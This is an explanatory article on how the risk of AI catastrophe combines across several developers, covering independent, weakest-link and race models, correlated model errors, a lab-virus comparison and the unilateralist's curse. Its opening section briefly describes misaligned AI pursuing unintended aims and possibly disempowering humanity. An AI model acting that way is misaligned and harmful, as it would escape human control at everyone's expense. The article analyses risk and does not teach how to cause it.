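# Least-careful-developer risk: how the chance of AI catastrophe adds up across many developers

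## What does the least-careful-developer claim say?

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that equal or surpass people at most intellectual work. Many researchers think that such a system could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of civilisation: mass death, say, or a permanent loss of human control over events. A catastrophe of that size would reach everyone, including the organisations that had taken every precaution. Hence a common worry, that the world's safety depends less on how well most developers behave than on how badly the worst of them does. (A developer, or lab, is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models.)

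The least-careful-developer claim is that the developer with the highest per-developer risk mainly determines the total risk for everyone. A developer's per-developer risk is the probability that its own AI causes a catastrophe.

### How one developer could harm everyone

Developers train their models on data rather than writing them line by line, so they cannot tell what a model will try to do just by inspecting it. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme, reports that some researchers argue a single organisation could permanently disempower humanity by deploying a highly capable misaligned AI. It also describes a variant in which no single system is that powerful, but a small share of all businesses deploy somewhat capable misaligned systems and the damage adds up.

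Harm can also come from an AI that does what its user wants. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer has not stopped it from doing so, one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that together make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and can often train away its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", or a thief has stolen them.

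People disagree about how likely any of this is, but many experts take the worry seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming business as usual. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, which is a lower threshold than the one above.

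Only "a handful" of organisations can build the strongest systems, according to *Leading AI companies*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* compares the computing power of five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The group also counts six leading AI firms in China. Which developers are at the frontier, the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, depends on the measure. On a composite of nine tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with a best score of 58. Google's best model scored 50 and that of the Chinese company Moonshot scored 46, while the best models whose weights could already be downloaded scored 32. Users who vote blind on the website Arena rank the developers differently. In the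 November table reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Google came first, Meta fourth and Anthropic seventh, while Moonshot was the highest-ranked Chinese developer at 22nd.

Epoch AI's *AI companies* applies no formal test for which developers count as near the frontier. Taken together, the evidence suggests that five or six are at or close to it in late 2026, and perhaps a dozen are within reach. A larger group of people can use a given capability, and that group grows over time. In cyber skills, for example, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the closed ones.

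### Three claims in one

People who say that the most reckless developer sets the risk may mean any of three things, and each depends on different facts. Suppose developers A, B and C have per-developer risks of 1, 2 and 10 per cent.

The accumulation claim is that every additional developer able to cause a catastrophe adds some chance of one. If the risks are independent, meaning that one developer's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance that all three avoid disaster is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 87.3 per cent, which leaves a total risk of 12.7 per cent. Most of that comes from C, but A and B raise it above C's own 10 per cent. Risk can accumulate without any reckless developer, since twenty developers as careful as A would together carry a risk of about 18 per cent. The claim holds only if a new developer could fail in circumstances where the others would not, and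 if its arrival doesn't make the others safer by enough to offset the risk it adds.

Under the stricter weakest-link claim, the total risk equals C's 10 per cent, and A and B add nothing. This is exactly true in the economic model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), where each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Catastrophe follows if any developer goes past a certain threshold of looseness, which is unknown but the same for all. If a moderately loose developer crosses the threshold, the loosest one does too, so the failures overlap completely and the total risk depends only on the loosest developer.

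Where they do not, the claim can still be roughly right if one developer's risk is much larger than the others'. If A's and B's risks fall to 0.1 per cent each and the risks remain independent, the total is 10.2 per cent, nearly all of it from C. In either case, the claim also requires that A and B cannot stop C's AI from doing its damage.

The selection claim concerns who acts or who wins. Polborn describes an earlier race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which only one team ever succeeds, the others then stop work, and the winner's safety choices alone decide whether catastrophe follows. The total risk is then the average of the three developers' risks, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. If A, B and C are equally likely to win, the total is 4.3 per cent. If C wins eight times in ten and the others once each, it is 8.3 per cent. The total can never exceed C's 10 per cent,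 but it approaches that figure as C, the least careful developer, becomes more likely to win.

Selection raises the risk only if careless developers are more likely to succeed, which might be the case because precautions take time. If careful teams tend to finish first, selection makes the world safer. Selection can also happen without a race. When several developers could each release a risky system and each judges the danger for itself, the one that goes ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

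All three claims can be partly true at once, but each suggests a different remedy: reducing the number of developers, raising the minimum standard of care, or changing the competition so that it no longer rewards haste.

### From sea walls to AI

The phrase "weakest link" comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of such a good can depend on the smallest contribution, rather than on the sum of contributions as economists had usually assumed. He imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall along their own shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island, so extra height anywhere else adds no protection. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives the formula X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is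 resident i's contribution and X is the protection everyone gets.

The best-shot good is at the other extreme, where X = max xᵢ and only the largest contribution counts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates it with a city with several walls, of which only the highest matters.

Hirshleifer drew a fairly hopeful conclusion about weakest-link goods. With a best-shot good, everyone is tempted to leave the work to someone else, but on Anarchia a resident who does that gets flooded. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, gives a two-person version from a textbook, in which building costs each person 1 and each gains 2 if both build. Each person does best to build if they expect their neighbour to build, for a profit of 1, and to do nothing if they expect their neighbour to do nothing. Both outcomes are stable, but the natural one to settle on is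 the better one, where both build.

This reassurance is weaker for AI developers. Nobody on Anarchia profits from having the lowest wall, but in Polborn's model a developer that loosens its restrictions gets a stronger product and a better chance of beating its rivals, so it has a reason to be the least careful.

Varian also shows that if people differ in how burdensome they find effort, the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on the person who finds it most burdensome. The more people there are, the worse the worst of them is likely to be. Having many developers can therefore be dangerous even where their separate risks do not add up, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very careless.

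Brooks objects that a worried resident of Anarchia could build a wall around all of their own land, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does, although this would cost more. The weakest-link rule therefore holds only if people cannot protect themselves separately. The same is true of the AI version, so it matters a great deal whether careful developers or governments could protect against damage from somebody else's system.

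Writers on AI adopted this vocabulary gradually, and they did not start with the weakest-link form. AI Impacts (2016) applied a scheme by the economist Scott Barrett, who sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. The article classed the technical problem of making a superintelligent AI safe as a "single best effort" good, like deflecting an asteroid. It classed keeping governments from seizing the benefits for themselves as "mutual restraint", like the non-use of nuclear weapons. It did not use Barrett's weakest-link category, which includes disease eradication and requires universal minimum standards.

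*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) more directly raises the idea that one group's choices might be enough to cause a catastrophe. It discusses "idiosyncratic risk-taking", in which one group, pursuing its own goals, exposes the global public to dangers that others would refuse. It suggests giving several groups a say over the same system, perhaps by letting each member of a committee order a shutdown. The overview by AI Safety Fundamentals, which draws on Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano, Allan Dafoe and others, starts from the same idea. It argues that a single actor may be enough, even one with good intentions, and that several pressures make it likely that somebody will act. Developers may misjudge the danger. They would also collect all the gains from deploying first while bearing only a small part of the added risk. And soon after one developer can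 build a dangerous system, many others can too. This account includes accumulation, weakest link and selection, though not under separate names.

At a 2024 meeting in Venice, reported in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, scientists warned that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) then applied Hirshleifer's terms in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They wrote that unsafe development in any location could create risks for everyone, much as a disease that arises in one place can cross borders. They also treated breakthroughs in safety techniques as a best-shot good. Both can be true because one team's discovery may be enough to show how to make an AI safe, but it doesn't protect anyone from a developer that doesn't use it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any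 AI risk mitigation* (2025) similarly argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, others might still deploy dangerous ones. By 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, was arguing that if only the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Past arguments for the claim rely on analogies and formal models. They establish that one bad decision could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but not how often one would.

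### Careful is not the same as low-risk

A careful developer does at least four things. It tests its models for dangerous abilities and unintended aims. It builds safeguards, such as refusals of harmful requests and monitoring of what the model does. It guards its weights against theft. It is also willing to delay or cancel a system that it cannot show to be safe, which is probably the most expensive of the four when rivals keep going. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* observes that the developer pays for such measures while the benefits go to society at large.

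A developer can do well on one of these practices and badly on another, so there may be no single "least careful" one. Even one practice is hard to judge from outside. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it meets the second level of a security scale from the research organisation RAND, but considers that level inadequate even for the models of the time. xAI said it could keep out motivated thieves who lack state backing, which the post calls "very implausible".

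Per-developer risk depends on the developer's conduct, how capable its AI is, how widely it deploys that AI, and how hard the AI is to control. A small lab that tests nothing may have a per-developer risk near zero if its model is far behind the frontier, while a conscientious lab with the world's most powerful system may have the highest. The least-careful-developer claim is strictly about the highest per-developer risk, although its name implies that the least careful developer has it.

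*AI Safety* (2024) goes further, arguing on philosophical grounds that care can make things worse. It compares AI with a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. Similarly, if an AI system is sure to fail eventually, a safety measure that only delays the failure until the system is more powerful adds to the harm. The conclusion follows from those assumptions, but they are strong. The argument doesn't apply to a measure that prevents the failure or gives people time to learn how to prevent it.

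A more practical doubt is whether the developers with a reputation for care actually pose a low risk. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, found dangerous gaps in the published safety policies of leading labs. The page *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the more cautious companies "still reckless" and says that observers grade Anthropic on a curve. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, though his estimate is for AI as a whole, not for any one company's share of the risk.

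According to the book, no team using anything like present methods could build a superintelligence without disaster. If this is right, every developer that builds one has a per-developer risk close to 100 per cent, and it hardly matters which of them is the least careful. The least-careful-developer claim matters only if care can greatly reduce the risk and some developers take that care while others do not.

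## How do the risks of separate developers combine?

Suppose five developers can each build an AI able to cause a catastrophe. Four are careful, with a per-developer risk of 1 per cent, and the fifth is careless, with a risk of 20 per cent. The total risk, which is the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, depends on those five numbers and on how the developers' failures relate to one another.

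### Three rules and one set of numbers

If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is one developer's risk. With four developers at 1 per cent and one at 20 per cent, this is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 23.2 per cent.

If the failures overlap completely, as in Polborn's model, the total risk is the largest p, 20 per cent, and the least-careful-developer claim is literally true.

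If only the first developer to arrive matters, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, each p is the chance of a catastrophe if that developer arrives first. The combined risk is the average of these values, weighted by each developer's chance of being first. It is 4.8 per cent if all the developers are equally likely to be first, and 12.4 per cent if the careless developer has a 60 per cent chance and the others have 10 per cent each.

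The table runs the same sums for some variations, which the following paragraphs take up.

| How the risks combine | Four at 1%, one at 20% | Careless one halved to 10% | Careful four halved to 0.5% | Ten developers at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23.2% | 13.5% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Complete overlap | 20% | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| Only the first counts, equal chances | 4.8% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 3% |
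| Only the first counts, careless one 60% likely to be first | 12.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | – |

When all the developers go ahead, the total can never be lower than the largest p or higher than the sum of all of them:

max pᵢ ≤ total ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The lower bound holds because whenever the careless developer causes a catastrophe, at least one developer has, so the chance of at least one failure can't be lower than the careless developer's own risk. The upper bound holds because adding the separate risks counts each outcome with one failure once and each outcome with two failures twice. The sum may therefore be higher than the chance of at least one failure, but it can't be lower.

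For the five developers, the bounds on the total risk are 20 and 24 per cent. Correlation can change the total by at most four points, so anyone who accepts the five figures has little reason to argue about it.

The total reaches the upper bound only if no two developers would fail in the same circumstances. That is unusual, but some AI risks may become more likely as others become less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if a takeover by misaligned AI turned out to be unrealistic, catastrophic misuse of AI might become more likely.

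When only the first developer to build a highly capable system matters, the total risk falls below 20 per cent because the careless developer may not be first. With a one-in-five chance of being first, it contributes 4 percentage points of risk instead of 20. This reduction applies only if the risk ends once the first system is built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reason to doubt that, arguing that the first highly capable system may prove harmless and a later, stronger one may not. A developer that came second could then still cause the catastrophe.

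### Where effort pays

If the developers' risks are independent, halving the careless developer's risk lowers the total from 23.2 to 13.5 per cent. Halving the risks of all four careful developers lowers it only to 21.6 per cent, and even making them completely safe would leave it at 20 per cent.

Most of that difference arises because the careless developer has more risk to remove. Reductions of the same size have nearly the same effect: taking one percentage point off the careless developer's risk lowers the total by 0.96 of a point (0.99⁴), while taking one point off a careful developer's lowers it by 0.78 (0.99³ × 0.80). If the careless developer refuses to listen and the careful ones are willing to improve, working with the careful ones is still worthwhile, but it can lower the total by at most 3.2 points.

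If ten developers each carry a 3 per cent risk and those risks are independent, the total is 26.3 per cent, which is higher than for the five developers with a reckless one among them. Making any one of the ten perfectly safe lowers the total only to 24.0 per cent, while halving the risk at all ten lowers it to 14.0 per cent. A regulator who relied on the least-careful-developer claim here would look for one especially risky developer, although all ten are equally risky.

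Correlation also matters far more in this case, because the same ten individual risks could combine to a total of anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent.

### Why the worst of a larger group tends to be worse

A simple model quantifies Varian's point that a larger group is likely to have a worse worst member. Suppose each developer's risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some ceiling c, independently of the others. The chance that one developer's risk is below a level x is x/c, so the chance that all n are below it is (x/c)ⁿ. The average value of the largest risk is the area under 1 − (x/c)ⁿ between 0 and c, which is c × n/(n + 1).

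With a ceiling of 20 per cent, a lone developer has an average risk of 10 per cent. The riskiest of two developers averages 13.3 per cent, the riskiest of five 16.7 and the riskiest of ten 18.2. If the developers' risks overlap completely, the combined risk equals that of the riskiest developer, so adding developers raises it only by these amounts, and most of the increase comes from the first few.

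If the developers' risks are independent, the worst developer matters much less than the others combined. With risks spread in the same way, averaging 10 per cent per developer, the average total is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 41 per cent for five developers and 65 per cent for ten, far above the risk from the worst one. So the total is close to the worst developer's risk only if the risks overlap a lot or one developer is far riskier than the rest, and an even spread of carefulness doesn't usually produce such an outlier.

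If recklessness is rare but extreme, a larger group of developers may be more likely to include a reckless one. If each developer has a 5 per cent chance of being reckless, a group of five has a 23 per cent chance of including at least one reckless developer, and a group of twenty has a 64 per cent chance. All these calculations assume that new developers resemble the existing ones and do nothing to make the others' AI less dangerous.

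### Years add up too

A risk figure means little without a time period. A developer that runs an independent risk of 1 per cent every year has an 18.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within twenty years, because 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.182. Its risk over 22 years is about the same as the careless developer's risk in one. If all five developers' figures are yearly, the combined risk passes 54 per cent in three years.

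Any rule that sets an acceptable level of risk has to account for this. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer should show, before it deploys its AI systems, that the chance of their causing a catastrophe is below some threshold, for example 0.1 per cent. The approval would cover a limited period, and an extension would require a new assessment. If ten developers each renewed every three months for three years, there would be 120 periods. If each period carried an independent risk of exactly 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 11.3 per cent. The paper counts much smaller disasters as catastrophes, including ones with thousands of deaths, and recommends lower thresholds for worse outcomes. This calculation suggests that those thresholds might have to be much lower.

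The risks a developer runs in different years can be correlated, just as the risks from different developers can. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a developer's methods are flawed, and that flawed methods carry a 10 per cent risk every year while sound ones carry none. The risk in the first year is 1 per cent. Over twenty years it comes to 8.8 per cent, rather than the 18.2 per cent it would be if each year's risk were an independent 1 per cent, because each safe year is evidence that the methods are sound. That evidence is weaker if each year's AI is much more capable than the last, because it may not apply to the new system.

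### A real case: laboratories that alter viruses

Biologists have argued over how the same kind of risk adds up across laboratories. Some laboratories alter flu viruses so that they spread through the air between mammals, partly to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. An escaped virus could harm people everywhere, whichever laboratory it came from.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the pandemic risk per laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year). US records showed 4 accidental infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. They multiplied this rate by the chance that an infected worker would set off a global outbreak, estimated at 5 to 60 per cent depending on the model, to get a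 pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year.

That multiplication is right, apart from some rounding, but their range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths for one pandemic contains an error. Their inputs (7 billion people, 24 to 38 per cent of them infected, and 1 to 60 per cent of those infected dying) give roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion. Their lowest expected toll, 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, fits the higher minimum, so "2 million" is probably a misprint for 20 million.

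Their estimate for 100 laboratory-years, such as ten laboratories working for ten years, is a pandemic risk of between 1.0 and 9.5 per cent. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had already warned that a moderate-sized research programme would pose substantial risks even if the chance of an accident was low. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, cite an estimate by Klotz for the 14 laboratories doing such work on bird flu in 2017. Klotz put the chance of a release from at least one of them over five years at 15.8 per cent, and the chance of a pandemic over the same period at about 2.5 per cent.

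Ron Fouchier, who carried out such experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, used the same accident records in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) and reached a far lower estimate. He pointed out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and argued that the rate for viruses should therefore be lower. He then assumed that sealed cabinets, training and similar precautions made an infection at least ten times less likely, and made further reductions for vaccines and antiviral drugs. He divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because they would go into quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. His estimate was less than one escape with onward spread every 33 billion years, a risk at least three million times lower than the pandemic risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby had calculated.

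In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought that drugs and vaccines might reduce a patient's infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. The original accident rate already included many vaccinated and treated workers, so adjusting for those protections again counted them twice. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not prove much either. By a standard statistical rule, it is compatible with any rate up to 3 divided by 2,044, or 0.15 per cent, which is only slightly below the 0.2 per cent they had used.

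Their best objection is that a laboratory's safeguards can fail together, while multiplying their failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff carried dangerous material out of the containment area, believing it was harmless. A mistake like that gets past the cabinets, the vaccines and the quarantine at once, so an estimate of one escape in 33 billion years is credible only if nobody ever makes one.

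A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific is closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the assessment put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent, which is still a fiftyfold range.

The dispute was about the risk at each laboratory, not how to add up the risks. Fouchier's figure was for a single, unusually well-protected laboratory. Even if it was right, it would be little help in estimating the total. Thirteen laboratories as safe as that and one with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year would together have a risk of almost exactly 0.1 per cent a year. Fouchier's conclusion allowed for this, since he supported restarting the research only at laboratories with comparable precautions.

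### How correlated are AI developers' failures?

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes a simple model of partial overlap, in which a common shock sometimes makes everyone fail together and otherwise each fails independently. Under this model, the number of developers matters unless their failures overlap almost completely. For the ten developers at 3 per cent each, the total risk is 15.5 per cent if the common shock accounts for half of each developer's risk. If it accounts for nine-tenths, the total is 5.7 per cent, which is still nearly twice the risk of any one developer.

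No AI has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so researchers can't count how often different developers' systems fail together in this way. They have instead measured how often different companies' models make the same mistakes on tests.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have produced 33 per cent agreement. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This matters because the developers able to cause a catastrophe are likely to have the best models.

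Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 open-ended maths problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times as many as the correlation between pairs of models would predict. The number of shared failures depends heavily on the test's format. When 79 science questions were multiple-choice, almost every question was answered correctly by at least one model, perhaps because one of so many models is likely to guess right. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on 10.

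Chen also proves that figures for pairs do not determine how often a larger group fails together. They also do not determine the chance that at least one member fails, as an example with two coin tosses shows. Suppose developer A fails if the first coin lands heads, B fails if the second coin lands heads, and C fails if the two coins differ. Any two of these failures are independent, and the chance of at least one is 75 per cent. If C instead fails when the coins match, every pair is still independent, but the chance of at least one failure is 100 per cent. Most of the published evidence is about pairs, so it can show that failures are correlated but not how likely it is that at least one developer fails.

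Studies of software show the same pattern of shared mistakes. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-interception program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs, and two or more programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Much of the overlap came from one geometrical error, in which many programs used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

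The worst program in their data, which is somewhat like a reckless developer, failed on 10,469 inputs. Only 429 inputs made more than one program fail, so at least 10,040 made only the worst one fail. Failures can therefore be strongly correlated across most of a group even when the others don't share most of the worst member's failures. Letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, but the world has no comparable protection from AI developers, because the careful ones cannot override a catastrophe that another causes.

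*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) supports the finding with a broader test of twelve models on 224 problems. Using different models gave more varied programs, but the programs still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Some of the highest figures should be discounted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, which is the same for all three models. The same events would surprise any three cautious forecasters, so part of the correlation comes from the shared outcomes rather than from the models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that more capable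 models also behave more alike as traders in a simulated market, though the result is based on 21 pairs of models.

However, there is some evidence that the best models don't always fail alike, at least on a small set of tasks. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most models' errors on 62 tasks had a correlation of about 0.90, but the correlation was only 0.12 for Claude and Gemini, the two best performers.

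*The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists three likely causes of the overlap: training on the same public internet text, similar fine-tuning with human feedback, and the same basic architecture. *Three Ceilings* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and can pass on its faults. It also assumes that as models improve, they lose their individual errors faster than their shared ones. If so, the ten developers' total risk would move from roughly the sum of their risks towards the largest of them, even if no developer changed how it worked.

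A wrong answer in a maths test is very different from a catastrophe, and the comparison is better for some routes to catastrophe than for others. If today's training methods stop working above some level of capability, as MIRI expects, every developer that uses them and reaches that level will have the same problem, so their failures will overlap. Stolen weights, skipped tests and rash decisions to release a model depend more on the individual developer. These also distinguish careless developers from careful ones, so the extra risk from a careless developer is probably less correlated with other developers' risk than the maths results suggest.

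A shared flaw also limits how much developers can reduce risk by being careful. If all five of the original developers had an additional 5 per cent chance of failing together, because of a fault in the methods they all use, the total risk would rise from 23.2 to 27.0 per cent. Each careful developer's own risk would rise from 1 per cent to almost 6 per cent, even though none had become less careful.

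## Is the developer that goes ahead the one that most underestimates the danger?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a risky decision to fall to whoever most underestimates the danger. It can arise even if no developers are greedy or reckless and they all want only what is best for the world.

### Honest error is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this happens when any one of several agents can carry out a project that affects everyone. In one example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. The grazier Thomas Austin did so in 1859, expecting that a few "could do little harm", and rabbits became the country's most hated pests.

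In the model, a project has a true value V for the common good, which is negative if the project does harm. Each of the N agents estimates this value as V plus a random error, and acts if its estimate is positive. The errors are independent and average zero, so no agent is biased towards optimism.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. An agent wrongly acts if its error is greater than 1. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is below x. One agent holds back with probability F(−V), here F(1), or 84.1 per cent. All N hold back with probability F(−V)ᴺ, so the chance that somebody acts is

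1 − F(−V)ᴺ

This comes to about 16 per cent for one agent, 50 per cent for four, 58 per cent for five and 82 per cent for ten.

V matters only relative to the size of the errors. If V is −2, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 2 per cent with one agent and 21 per cent with ten. If V is −3, it is only about 1 per cent with ten. The curse is therefore weak when a project is so bad that almost any honest estimate of its value is negative. Experts disagree widely about the danger from advanced AI, which suggests that errors about it are large.

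Good projects are rarely blocked. If V is +1, the project is dropped only if all five agents underestimate it badly, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. Each agent's errors are symmetrical, but the group in effect acts on its highest estimate, so nearly all its mistakes consist of going ahead when it shouldn't. The average of many estimates tends towards the truth, but the highest of five is on average 1.16 too high, and the highest of ten is 1.54 too high.

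### The winner's curse and a stricter threshold

The same effect occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. When an item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much, the bidder with the highest estimate wins and probably pays too much. A rational bidder allows for this by working out what the item would be worth if her estimate were the highest, and bids less.

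An agent facing the unilateralist's curse can reason in the same way. Its choice affects the outcome only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have all seen less encouraging evidence. It should therefore act only if its estimate is above zero by some margin. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for projects whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, assuming that all agents apply the same rule. The threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

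With four agents and a project worth −1, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance of a wrong decision to act from 50 to about 9 per cent. But it also prevents a project worth +1 about 6 per cent of the time, instead of almost never.

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that when identical agents share the same aims and cannot communicate, none of them can improve the result by departing alone from the best common strategy. Agents who care only about the common good would therefore follow that strategy without enforcement, provided they had worked it out.

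People are not very good at this kind of reasoning. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from Holt and Sherman's 1994 experiments, in which buyers bid for something whose value only the seller knew. In a version where failing to reason this way leads buyers to bid too much (a winner's curse), the average bid was 3.78, while standard theory predicted about 3. In a version where the same mistake should make them bid too little, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1. When the mistake made no difference, they bid almost exactly the predicted amount.

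### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest three ways of doing this. Agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If they cannot talk, or still disagree afterwards, each can correct its estimate for the curse, as the stricter threshold does. Or each can keep its opinion but let the group decide, for example by following existing laws or holding a majority vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias.

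The three approaches do not work equally well. In an example from *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, each agent sees a red or green light that is right 75 per cent of the time. The table gives results for five agents with independent lights, assuming the project is equally likely to be good or bad and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

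| Rule | Bad project goes ahead | Good project does not | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on a green light | 76% | 0.1% | 38% |
| Each acts on a green light 43% of the time | 43% | 14% | 29% |
| One chosen agent decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The second rule is the best that identical agents can do without communicating. Letting one agent decide is better still, even though this ignores four of the five lights. A vote uses all five. In this example it gives the same answer as pooling the evidence, because the lights are equally reliable.

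Scientists have sometimes coordinated in this way. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

It is less clear who should vote. If only those able to carry out a project can vote, this leaves out anyone who thought the project such a bad idea that they never acquired the ability. For AI, this would exclude researchers who refused to help build frontier systems. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that a country should have a vote if it plans to go ahead whatever the result. A developer with such a plan could restrain its rivals while giving up nothing.

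### Would the world have been better off with more conformity?

"The Unilateralist's Curse" concedes that history does not clearly support its principle of conformity. Mavericks brought about much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. The 2013 version says the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Both versions discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

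They reply, in part, that successful mavericks are easier to remember than harmful ones. They also suggest that past societies pressured people too much to conform, and that the curse may have partly offset this pressure. If the pressure persists, removing only the curse could make matters worse.

In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein (2020) argues that dissenters still risk punishment or the loss of funding and promotion, and that in most fields the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the drawbacks. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, he thinks that people already understand the harms and that well-meaning individuals who act alone are a minor part of the problem. He wants opponents of an action to argue from its specific harms rather than from a general rule.

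One reader replied below the essay that acting alone may be good "until it suddenly isn't". In the case of AI, this seems to be the better argument, because the historical record consists of mistakes that the world survived and is weak evidence about a technology whose mistakes might be permanent. The curse does give a developer a reason to trust its own favourable estimate less, but Hornbein is right that it isn't evidence that a particular system is dangerous.

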